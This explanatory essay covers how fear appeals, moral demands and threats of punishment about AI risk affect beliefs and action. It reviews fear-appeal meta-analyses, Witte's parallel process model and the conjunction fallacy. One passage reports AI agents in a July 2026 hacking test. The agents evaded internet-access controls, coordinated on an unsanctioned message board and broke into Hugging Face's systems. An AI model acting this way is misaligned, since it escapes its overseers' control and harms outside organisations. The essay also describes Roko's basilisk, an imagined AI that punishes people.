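# How Fear, Moral Pressure and Threats of Punishment Affect Beliefs and Action about AI

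## Warnings, moral demands and threats of punishment, and how their effects are measured

In May 2023, leading artificial intelligence (AI) scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who argue about such risks often want to motivate their listeners as well as inform them. Some describe the catastrophe to win support for a law or a halt to AI development, others tell listeners that they have a duty to help, and a few have suggested that a future AI will punish people who didn't help. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have developed ways to test how such messages affect people, mostly through research on health, charity and politics.

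Three invented messages show how these arguments differ:

- "AI systems more capable than we are could slip out of our control, and this could kill everyone. Support a halt until someone knows how to make them safe."
- "You understand the danger and you have the means to help. You are obliged to help prevent it, and if you do nothing, part of the blame is yours."
- "A powerful AI will exist one day. It will know who could have helped to build it and did not, and it will harm them."

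The warning about a loss of control is a fear appeal, a message that describes a danger in order to move people to a recommended action. Its second sentence states the action, which listeners would otherwise have to guess. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, a discussion of research on fear appeals, gives their typical form as a conditional: if you do not do what we recommend, something terrible will happen to you.

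That wording would fit a threat of punishment equally well. In a warning, the harm follows from the danger, as lung cancer follows from smoking, whereas in a threat of punishment some agent deliberately harms those who do not comply. The listener's personal stake also differs. Extinction would kill the people who campaigned against it along with those who ignored it, so one person's effort barely changes that person's own chances, while punishment would depend on what the individual had done.

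A moral appeal is a message that people are obliged to act, or would be at fault if they did not. Economists call this moral suasion. In *Moral suasion and charitable giving*, Balafoutas and Rezaei (2022) tested one such appeal by telling participants that giving to charity was right because "it is everyone's duty to help the ones in need". That message is not frightening, but a moral appeal about AI usually relies on a warning, since a duty to prevent a catastrophe presupposes that one is possible.

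People who issue warnings or moral demands about AI usually want listeners to restrain it by slowing it down, regulating it or working on its safety. The threat of punishment instead pushes people to help build AI, because the imagined punisher is an AI that wants to exist. The best-known version is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010. Most readers of the blog where it appeared rejected it, according to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Some warnings and moral demands also favor building AI. A politician may warn that a rival country will build dangerous AI first and conclude that their own country should hurry, and a doctor may argue for a duty to develop AI that cures disease.

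### What makes an argument speculative

An argument is speculative when its key steps depend on events or systems that nobody has yet observed. A speculative argument can still be right. Predictions about the future aren't speculative if they rest on things people have already observed, as a tide table does.

The argument behind the extinction warning has several steps: developers build systems that can defeat their safeguards, the systems do things nobody asked for, people fail to stop them, and everyone dies. Evidence may arrive for one step and not the others, so it makes more sense to ask which steps are speculative than to give the whole argument one permanent label. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) called the extinction narrative "largely speculative" when reporting surveys from the first half of 2024.

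Some loss of control over AI has already been documented, though extinction remains a forecast. During a test of hacking skill in July 2026, OpenAI agents got around the controls on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" in which agents took dangerous actions that no human directed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI testing organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

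The threat of punishment has not gained comparable support. It depends on an AI taking revenge on people for not having built it, and nobody has observed an AI do this.

### Persuasive and true

A message's effect on people does not show whether it is true. Warnings about tobacco frighten smokers, and tobacco does cause cancer, but false rumours about vaccines have also persuaded parents to refuse them. A warning that leaves everyone unmoved may still be correct. Experimenters who find that a warning raises people's estimates of the risk from AI have therefore learned how the warning affects its readers, but not how large the risk is.

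An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and a survey cannot settle either question. The soundness of a fear appeal depends on how likely the danger is and whether the recommended action would reduce it. For a moral appeal, it depends on whether the obligation exists and how much it demands of one person. For a threat of punishment, it depends on whether the punishing agent would exist and have any reason to carry out the threat.

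### Belief, emotion, intention and behaviour

Someone who reads the warning about a loss of control may come to think extinction more likely, which is a change in belief. She may also feel afraid. She may tell a researcher that she intends to write to her representative, and she may then write the letter, which a researcher could observe. Each of these effects can happen without the others. For example, a person may accept a frightening forecast calmly, or may be too worried to sleep and still do nothing about it.

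Beliefs about a harm from AI include both how likely it is and how bad it would be. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They later realised that this question might mix the two, so in later work they had participants rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred. When participants answer only one general question about concern, someone who rates extinction as very grave but very unlikely looks much like someone who rates it as moderate on both counts.

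Research on vaccination shows why the choice of outcome matters. Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reviewed 54 studies. Thirteen measured attitudes to vaccination, and nine of these found a statistically significant effect. Of the 38 that measured the intention to get vaccinated, 18 found a significant positive effect and four found a negligible or negative one. These tallies are crude, because a small study can miss a real effect and the review included many messages that only stressed losses over gains, which is not always frightening. Still, the messages looked more effective when judged by attitudes than by intentions. Limbu and Huhmann list actual vaccination among the outcomes that researchers have rarely studied.

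Behaviour is harder to measure because the participant has to give something up. Balafoutas and Rezaei let each participant choose between keeping $3 and keeping $2 with $3 going to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. Among those who received the message about duty, 49.6 per cent gave up the dollar, compared with 41.7 per cent of those who received no message. The money was real, though the amount was small and the setting artificial.

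### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly assigned groups different messages and compare their answers. Hoes and Gilardi ran three, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential risks from AI. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison. Because assignment was random, the groups were alike on average beforehand, both in their politics and in how much they already worried. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the headlines are the likely cause.

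A survey taken before and after an event gives weaker evidence of what changed people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports one such survey from a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group that attended a talk on another topic. Any change in the audience's views may have come from the speaker's arguments, from being among other interested people, or from answering the same questions twice.

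The two designs can be combined. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) questioned participants before and after they read a briefing packet. The study mainly examined language that describes AI systems as if they were people. It also included a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all.

Most experiments of this type measure effects minutes after the message. They provide little evidence of what participants will think in a month, after they have seen other messages and forgotten much of this one.

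### What an effect of 0.3 looks like

Researchers use different scales, so they often convert their results into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Researchers write this effect size as d, or as g after a small correction that matters mainly in small samples.

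Suppose that a survey measures worry about AI from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50, the group that read a warning averages 56, and the standard deviation is 20 in both. Then:

d = (56 − 50) / 20 = 0.3

If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, the formulas in Pearson's *Cohen's d effect size calculator* give an overlap of about 88 per cent between the two groups. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the warning would be the more worried about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the warning had no effect. One person's answer would therefore be a poor guide to which group that person had been in.

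The same shift looks larger at the top of the scale. In this example, about 16 per cent of the control group score above 70, compared with 24 per cent of those who read the warning. If only very worried people join campaigns, a modest change in the average could increase the number of potential recruits by half.

A convention that goes back to the statistician Jacob Cohen treats a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels are rough. Even at 0.8 the curves overlap by 69 per cent, and Scientifically Sound's tutorial *Cohen's d* (2017) notes that many individuals will go against the overall pattern even when an effect is large. Nor does d show how a change was spread across readers. It would be much the same if everyone became six points more worried or if a fifth of the readers jumped by thirty points while the rest stayed where they were. Effects of the same size can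 also differ in importance. The rise in donations that Balafoutas and Rezaei found works out at only about 0.16, but giving away money is a bigger step than choosing a higher point on a scale.

### Answers that please the researcher

Participants may guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Methodologists call the resulting distortion a demand effect. It is a natural concern in studies of AI warnings, because someone who has just read five headlines about extinction and is then asked about extinction can probably guess what the researcher hopes to find.

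Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for the problem directly. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the study was about or which result the researchers expected. On average, this made no detectable difference to the results. Even when they offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, the results shifted only in some cases. A post on a statistics blog, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), suggested a possible explanation, that people who barely read the instructions cannot act on a hint. Such inattention would also weaken the effect of the message under study.

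*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies in which experimenters gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. The cues shifted answers towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21 on average, but the prediction interval for a new setting ran from −0.46 to 0.89, so in some settings answers may well move away from it. That average is uncomfortably close to the 0.3 in the example above. But ordinary survey experiments don't tell participants the hypothesis, and each participant sees only one of the messages. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes from recent evidence that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. It seems reasonable to trust a sizeable effect from a randomised study, and to be more careful with small effects and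 with surveys that ask the same question before and after a message.

### From intention to behaviour

Asking people what they intend to do is easy, and their answers help predict what they later do. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies. This is large for psychology, but it does not show whether people act differently after a message changes their intentions. For example, people who already like running both intend to run and go running without anyone persuading them.

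Measuring how much a change in intentions affects behaviour requires experiments that alter people's intentions and then observe what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 such tests. Intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. If the same proportion held for a warning about AI that raised intentions by d = 0.3, behaviour would change by about d = 0.16. This is only a rough estimate, because the proportion varies with the action.

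Most of the shortfall comes from people who intend to act but don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". Some forget, miss the opportunity or never take the preparatory steps, and others have second thoughts when the time comes. These problems prevent easy actions less often than hard ones, so a promise to sign a petition about AI is a better predictor of action than a promise to change careers over it.

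Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict behaviour better when they rest on a person's own view of the outcome than on social pressure, and that people who feel a moral obligation are more likely to follow through. Worry can make people less likely to do so. In one study they describe, people who were anxious about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even though they had firmly intended to go.

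## How fear leads to action or to avoidance

A frightening message about a health risk can lead people to see a doctor, or it can lead them to skip an appointment, which eases their anxiety for the day but leaves the problem unresolved. Psychologists have been trying since the 1950s to explain why responses differ. One widely used explanation is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte introduced in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*.

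Witte drew on several older theories. In the 1950s and 1960s, Irving Janis and others treated fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that people want to end, somewhat like hunger. A moderately frightening message gives people a reason to take its advice, because doing so brings relief. If the message frightens them too much, they can get relief sooner by ignoring it. Persuasion would therefore rise with fear up to a point and then fall, forming an inverted U. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes this approach as a search for the optimal level of fear.

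Howard Leventhal argued in 1970 that people must deal with both a danger and their own fear, and that they can manage one while neglecting the other. He called these responses danger control and fear control. Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, from 1975, focused on people's beliefs about the danger and the recommended action. Witte used those beliefs to predict which of Leventhal's responses would dominate, and she made fear itself central to the explanation again.

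### The steps of the model

According to Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. In 1988, for example, American officials advised some 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded. People underestimated how serious radon was and assumed that their own homes had less of it than average.

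Someone who feels threatened then judges the recommended action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker may be sure that quitting would protect her lungs but also sure that she can't quit. If the message addresses neither point, people rely on past experience and prior beliefs.

Witte uses skin cancer to show how the responses differ. A man who thinks he is at risk and trusts sunscreen decides to wear it at the beach, which is danger control. A man who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help him controls his fear instead, by refusing to think about the disease. Fear control can also mean denying the danger or angrily rejecting the message as manipulative, which is called reactance. Witte reports that fear control interferes with danger control. For example, a person who is denying the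 threat of AIDS doesn't ask a partner to use condoms.

In this model, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether that response is action or avoidance. Witte calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. Suppose a campaign makes its posters steadily more gruesome. People who are confident that they can protect themselves never reach the critical point, so they become increasingly willing to act. People with no such confidence reach it immediately. People with moderate confidence become more willing for a while and then give up, so the inverted U would describe only them.

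### Scoring a response to an AI warning

Researchers try to predict a person's response with the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale, a questionnaire that Witte and three colleagues published in 1996. According to teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh, the scorer adds up the answers about threat and those about efficacy separately, then subtracts the threat score from the efficacy score. A positive result indicates danger control and a negative result indicates fear control.

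*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) adapts Witte's statements to illnesses such as cancer and diabetes. The table below adapts them to a warning about a loss of control over AI, which includes a request that readers write to their representative. It shows invented readers' answers on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree). A real questionnaire would have several statements for each belief.

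| Statement | Joan | Martin | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control over AI would have very serious effects. (severity) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| I am at risk from a loss of control over AI. (likelihood) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Threat score** | **8** | **8** | **3** |
| Writing to my representative would help to prevent it. (response efficacy) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| I am able to write to my representative. (self-efficacy) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
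| **Efficacy score** | **9** | **6** | **7** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **+1** | **−2** | **+4** |

Joan and Martin are equally worried and equally able to write a letter. Martin doesn't believe a letter would do any good, so the model predicts that he will try to put AI out of his mind. A more frightening warning would make him more likely to do so. The Pittsburgh slides recommend that messages for people like Martin deal only with efficacy, because such people are already too scared.

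The subtraction makes sense only for people who already feel threatened. Ruth isn't worried about AI, so under Witte's model she would do nothing. But she has the highest score, and researchers who follow the rule literally would conclude that she is protecting herself. *Risk perception related to COVID-19 among the Iranian general population* interprets positive scores in this way.

Subtracting threat from efficacy can also exaggerate fear control. *Response to self-care practice messages among patients with diabetes mellitus* reports a survey of 343 patients in Ethiopia, whose average scores out of 100 were 79.8 for threat and 79.2 for efficacy. With averages so close, a patient who took the disease very seriously and felt well able to manage it could still score slightly below zero. Subtraction put 50.4 per cent of the patients in fear control, but when the researchers sorted patients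 into high and low groups on each score, only 17.8 per cent combined high threat with low efficacy. Martin's −2 is therefore a prediction that he avoids the subject, and a researcher would still have to find out whether he does. The wording of an AI version of the scale would also need testing. Gould, Watt and colleagues tested the scale on 121 Aboriginal Australian smokers because nobody had validated it for them.

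Adding severity to likelihood creates the same problem as asking one general question about concern, because a 5 for severity and a 1 for likelihood give the same threat score as two 3s. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) describes an alternative in which severity, likelihood and efficacy are multiplied, so motivation is zero if any of them is zero. If that is right, no description of extinction, however vivid, will motivate someone who is certain it can't happen.

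### What the pooled experiments found

Hundreds of experiments have tested fear appeals, nearly all on subjects other than AI. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants, the largest collection up to that time. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The researchers combined each sample's results for attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single number. On average, the frightening messages moved people towards what the messages recommended by d = 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

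The effect was about twice as large when the message included a statement about efficacy (0.43) as when it did not (0.21). It was also larger for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for repeated ones, such as exercising (0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that these comparisons are correlational. Experiments on vaccination and exercise differ in many ways besides how often people have to act, and any of those differences could affect the results.

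They also tested the inverted U, though only 21 samples included the three or more levels of fear that the test requires. High fear worked about as well as moderate fear, with a difference of −0.05 and an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. This suggests that extra fear stops helping at some point, but the interval is also consistent with a moderate gain or loss. Experiments that compare different groups of people may be poorly suited to detecting the curve. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point out that studies tracking changes within the same person have found one.

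Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis counted only intentions and behaviour. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, the average effect was 0.31. This is not independent confirmation of the 0.29, because most of the data were the same. Bigsby and Albarracín started from the earlier list of studies, kept about half of its samples and added only 15 new comparisons.

Their main contribution was to separate information that the recommended action works from information that people are able to carry it out, which earlier researchers had usually lumped together. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the action works, compared with 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were able to carry out the action made no detectable difference, with an average effect of 0.29 when this encouragement was included and 0.31 when it wasn't.

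For a cleaner comparison, Bigsby and Albarracín used 15 papers that reported varying efficacy information within the same experiment. Frightening messages with information about response efficacy outperformed those without it by 0.73. When experimenters varied both kinds of efficacy information together, the advantage was 0.81, statistically indistinguishable from 0.73. These effects are large, but the 15 papers included only 2,166 participants.

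The evidence against encouragement is weaker than the evidence for explaining that the remedy works. Only one of the 84 papers in the meta-analysis, a 1987 experiment on exercise, varied self-efficacy information on its own. Bigsby and Albarracín also suggest that the encouraging messages may have been less convincing than the messages about the remedy. The finding still fits Martin's case, because he already knows how to write a letter and hearing that it is easy would not answer his doubt.

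### Why researchers disagree about backfire

A fear appeal backfires if it leaves people less inclined to take the recommended action than they would have been without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified circumstances in which this happens. Even messages without an efficacy statement had a positive average effect. Many practitioners nevertheless believe that a message backfires whenever it frightens people and offers no remedy. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary for health communicators, warns that messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce a risk.

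Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a much more cautious conclusion because they included far fewer studies. They accepted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently. This design needs at least four groups, and it lets researchers compare the effect of a strong threat at high and low efficacy. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and colleagues recommended threatening messages only where pilot studies have shown that the intervention raises efficacy.

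Tannenbaum and colleagues gained a lot of data by including studies that measured only attitudes or intentions, or that never varied efficacy, but they then had to compare messages with efficacy statements from some studies with messages without them from others. Peters and colleagues could compare like with like, but they had only six studies, so one unusual experiment could change the result. Their finding also does not show that frightening messages make people behave worse. If threat has no effect when efficacy is low, such a message wastes effort and may be cruel, but does no harm to behavior.

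The two meta-analyses also differ in what they mean by a lack of efficacy. A message that mentions no remedy can still reach people who already know one, such as smokers who know that quitting would help. The effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements may come largely from such people, while Witte's prediction of fear control applies to people who have no remedy.

A stricter test is to tell people that the recommended action doesn't work. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the action, and the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. In ten comparisons the message described the action as hard to perform, and the average effect was 0.09, which was not distinguishable from zero. Researchers seldom run such experiments, probably because they consider it unethical to discourage people from protecting themselves. Some of the positive results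 may have occurred because the frightening messages were more persuasive than the comparison messages in other ways.

Some people can react badly without the average showing it. Some individual samples had negative results, including an HIV prevention experiment that Witte co-authored (−0.32). Its 122 participants were too few to rule out chance. Its message also included an efficacy statement, so the result doesn't support the theory that messages backfire when they offer no remedy.

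Experiments may also miss the most common form of avoidance, because participants usually have to sit through the message, while people at home can turn off the television. Moussaoui and colleagues left avoidance out of their study because it is difficult to measure in an online survey. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected their results to hold for real campaigns but said researchers still needed to test this.

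### Whether fear does the work

Only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 fear-appeal samples included a measure of fear. In those 71, people who saw the stronger message reported much more fear than the comparison group (d = 1.00). This shows that the messages were frightening, but not that the fear changed anyone's mind. A photograph of a diseased lung can also cause disgust or convey new information, and either might persuade a smoker.

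Road safety messages can frighten people without clearly persuading them. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, examined 13 experiments and found a large effect on fear, equivalent to a correlation of 0.64. But in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, the 27 samples on driving safety had an average persuasive effect of 0.11, with an interval that included zero.

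Experiments on the steps of Witte's model have had mixed results. Moussaoui and colleagues randomly assigned 230 people, mostly in Mexico, to one of three versions of an online Red Cross course about unhealthy habits. One version described only the threats, another followed the threats with practical advice, and the third gave the advice first. There was no detectable difference in how the versions affected intentions, but the sample was too small to reveal modest differences. People who felt more able to act had stronger intentions, and people who tried not to think about the diseases had weaker ones, as Witte would expect. But people who felt more able to act were also more likely to deny the information, which the model does not explain.

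*No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, a study of COVID-19 messages, gives similarly partial support. It reports that perceived efficacy predicted people's intention to follow health advice, while perceived threat had no detectable effect. Moussaoui and colleagues cite the 1984 conclusion of communication researchers Franklin Boster and Paul Mongeau that "none of the fear appeal explanations are consistent with the available evidence". Mongeau later concluded that little had changed. Campaigners can still use the finding that telling people what works helps, but they have less reason to trust the model's account of what happens in a frightened reader's mind.

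### Reminders of death

Warnings about extinction remind readers that they may die. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death protect themselves from anxiety by strengthening their self-esteem. They may do so even when their self-esteem depends on the habit that endangers them. A man who tans because it makes him feel attractive might cling to tanning after reading that skin cancer could kill him. By the same reasoning, a programmer who takes pride in building powerful AI might become more attached to that work after reading a warning about extinction, though applying the theory to AI developers in this way is speculative.

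The theory also distinguishes immediate defences from delayed ones. Right after a reminder of death, people look for reasons to dismiss it. Later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they pursue self-esteem and long-term goals such as a healthy life. A fear appeal that mentions death should therefore work better after a delay than immediately.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested these predictions with the 89 samples whose messages mentioned death. They found no statistically clear support for any of them:

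- When the recommended action could raise self-esteem, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.22 for messages that did not.
- When the action meant giving up a source of self-esteem, the effects were −0.11 and 0.48.
- Among messages that mentioned death, the effect was 0.16 on the same day, 0.79 within two weeks and 0.35 after that.

All of these differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the confidence intervals overlap. Some of the averages are based on very few samples (six for the 0.48 and five for the 0.79). The −0.11 is the closest result to a backfire effect in the meta-analysis, but its interval runs from −0.41 to 0.18. These results give little reason to rely on the theory, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

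Direct attempts to repeat the theory's experiments have cast more doubt on it. In Many Labs 4, a group of American laboratories repeated an early study in which thinking about death had strengthened people's preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. The pooled results showed almost no effect. Supporters of the theory replied that the project had departed from its own plan about which data to include, and that they found the effect when they followed the plan. With its basic result in such doubt, the theory is a poor basis for predicting how people will react to extinction warnings.

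### What changes when the danger is AI

About 80 per cent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis concerned health. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while those about the environment averaged 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for a category that combined the environment with social issues, so the size of the gap is uncertain. No individual can solve environmental problems or those posed by AI, and this similarity could matter.

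Sunscreen lowers a person's risk whether or not anyone else uses it, but a letter about AI helps only if many other people also put pressure on governments or companies and those institutions respond. The relevant belief is collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can reduce the danger. Martin gave a 1 to the statement that writing to his representative would help to prevent a loss of control. He might give a 4 to the statement that it would help if a million people wrote. With that wording, his efficacy score would rise from 6 to 9 and his result would change from −2 to +1. The questionnaire would then classify him as being in danger control, although his beliefs had not changed.

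Martin might not write even if he has a strong sense of collective efficacy. He can leave the work to others if he expects a million letters without his, and he may see no point in adding to them if he expects only a few dozen. He doesn't face this choice with sunscreen, because other people's sunscreen won't protect him. An AI campaign may therefore have to persuade people that others will take part and that their own contribution still matters, two beliefs that the health questionnaires don't measure.

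The recommended action is also less clear for AI than for health risks. A health campaign can truthfully say that condoms greatly reduce the risk of HIV. People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to halt its development, regulate it, fund safety research or help a careful developer stay ahead. Bigsby and Albarracín advise campaigners always to include information that the recommended action works. For AI, this often means making a claim that nobody has been able to test. If the advocate sounds more certain about the remedy than the evidence allows, the claim could make the warning more persuasive but the argument less sound.

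Finally, nobody has lived through a catastrophe of the kind these warnings describe. Witte argues that when a message gives no information about efficacy, people fall back on past experience. Most adults know someone who has been treated for cancer, but they have no comparable way to judge an AI catastrophe or a proposed remedy. Some may treat it as a distant problem for other people, as previous generations treated radon. Others may turn to fear control. Witte argues that dangers that are both dreaded and poorly understood, such as nuclear accidents, encourage this response because they combine high perceived threat with low perceived efficacy.

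People in that position may still want practical information. After Chernobyl, pollsters surveyed people living near two French nuclear power stations. On average, 11 per cent wanted to know about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Witte uses the poll to criticise authorities who tried to reassure people about the danger without telling them what to do.

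She also treats angry protests by people who live next to a reactor as reactance, and therefore as fear control. That classification is questionable when only a government or a company can remove the danger, because protest may then be one of the few ways an ordinary person can act on it. A researcher who applied Witte's categories to AI without changing them could record protesters as avoiding a danger they were trying to reduce.

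## How warnings and imagined scenarios change beliefs about AI risk

A smoker can look up how many smokers have had lung cancer, but no comparable record exists for judging how likely an AI catastrophe is. Many people start instead from a description, such as a news story, a novel or a month-by-month forecast of how things go wrong. Psychologists have studied how descriptions affect judgements of probability since the 1970s, and political scientists have recently tested a few warnings about AI directly.

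### Why a described future seems more likely

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, studied it in experiments with 877 participants. Things that came to mind easily were generally more common, so the shortcut often works. But other factors also affected how easily things came to mind, and these led participants to make systematic errors.

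*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002), an essay on fear and the law, gives examples from insurance. People who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then declines steadily as the memory fades.

People can't recall examples of an event that has never happened, but they can still imagine it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students were more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning. A book chapter by Reynolds and colleagues describes a 1982 experiment in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it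 could happen to them.

How easily people can picture an event also affects how likely they think it is. Reynolds and colleagues had students imagine catching a disease. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, the students afterwards thought they were less likely to catch it. By the same logic, a killer robot should seem more likely than an AI that quietly gains influence over a power grid, regardless of which is more probable.

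These experiments are old and mostly small, and such studies often overestimate effects. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 28 published psychology findings with thousands of participants. The median effect size was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications. Imagining an event may well make it seem more likely, but by less than the early studies suggest.

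In a national survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, frightening pictures of AI had no detectable effect on opinions about developing, funding or banning it. Some participants saw menacing AIs from films, while others saw virtual assistants, personal robots or no picture. Film robots may be so familiar that one more picture makes no difference. However, people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one comparing it to Pandora's box. The hopeful text may have reassured people, the other may have worried them, or both.

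### How detail can mislead

Tversky and Kahneman argue in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people rely on a few rules of thumb when they judge uncertain events. For instance, people tend to believe a coherent story. In 1982 the two psychologists asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average.

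An invasion and a break in relations cannot be more likely together than the break alone, because relations break off in every case where both happen and might also break off for some other reason. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the story more convincing because it supplied a reason for the break, but each added event can only make a story less probable.

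The table below applies this to an invented story about AI. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds an AI that can defeat its safeguards. | 80% | 80% |
| The AI does dangerous things that nobody asked for. | 70% | 56% |
| It gets into computers outside the company. | 70% | 39% |
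| People fail to stop it. | 60% | 24% |
| Everyone dies. | 50% | 12% |

Each step is at least 50 per cent likely, but the whole story is only about 12 per cent likely. A reader who finds every step plausible could easily think the story is much more likely than that.

Multiplying the estimates for each step can also give an answer that is too low. An AI that has defeated its safeguards and broken into other computers is probably more capable than an average AI, so people would find it harder to stop. Someone who ignored this when estimating the fourth step would choose too low a number, and making the same mistake at several steps would make the final answer much too low.

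The 12 per cent is also the probability of this story alone, and there may be other ways AI could cause extinction. If there were three independent ways, each with a 12 per cent probability, the chance of extinction by at least one of them would be about 32 per cent.

People seem to overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from bags, with each marble returned after it was drawn. Most would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red than on drawing one from a bag that was half red, though the first bet wins only 48 per cent of the time. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red, though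 that bet wins 52 per cent of the time.

If people judge AI in the same way, they will overestimate the chance of any one detailed catastrophe and underestimate the chance that something goes badly wrong in one of many possible ways. Both sceptics and worriers can therefore find support in this research, but it does not show which error is larger.

### When a scenario is real evidence

A detailed story should sometimes raise a reader's estimate of a risk, because it can describe a possibility the reader had missed. People are bad at noticing what is missing from their list of possibilities. In a 1978 experiment, participants studied a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the diagram left out several major causes, participants barely increased their estimate for "all other problems".

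Ruth, who rated her own risk from AI at 1 out of 5, may believe that people could lose control of AI only if somebody gave it command of weapons. She puts the chance of that at 1 per cent. Then she reads a story in which AI agents break out of a hacking test and into another company's computers. She had never considered this, and after checking that it is technically possible, she adds 2 percentage points to her estimate. She has made no mistake in tripling it to 3 per cent.

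She would be wrong to raise her estimate again after seeing a film of the same story, because the film would show her no new route. She would also be wrong to expect the events to unfold as the author told them, in the same month and at the same company. Those details make the story easier to follow but less likely to come true as written.

Ruth should also consider who chose the story. A skilled writer can invent a plausible path to almost any outcome, including one where AI goes well. If she reads only about catastrophes, she will learn many ways things can go wrong and few ways to prevent them.

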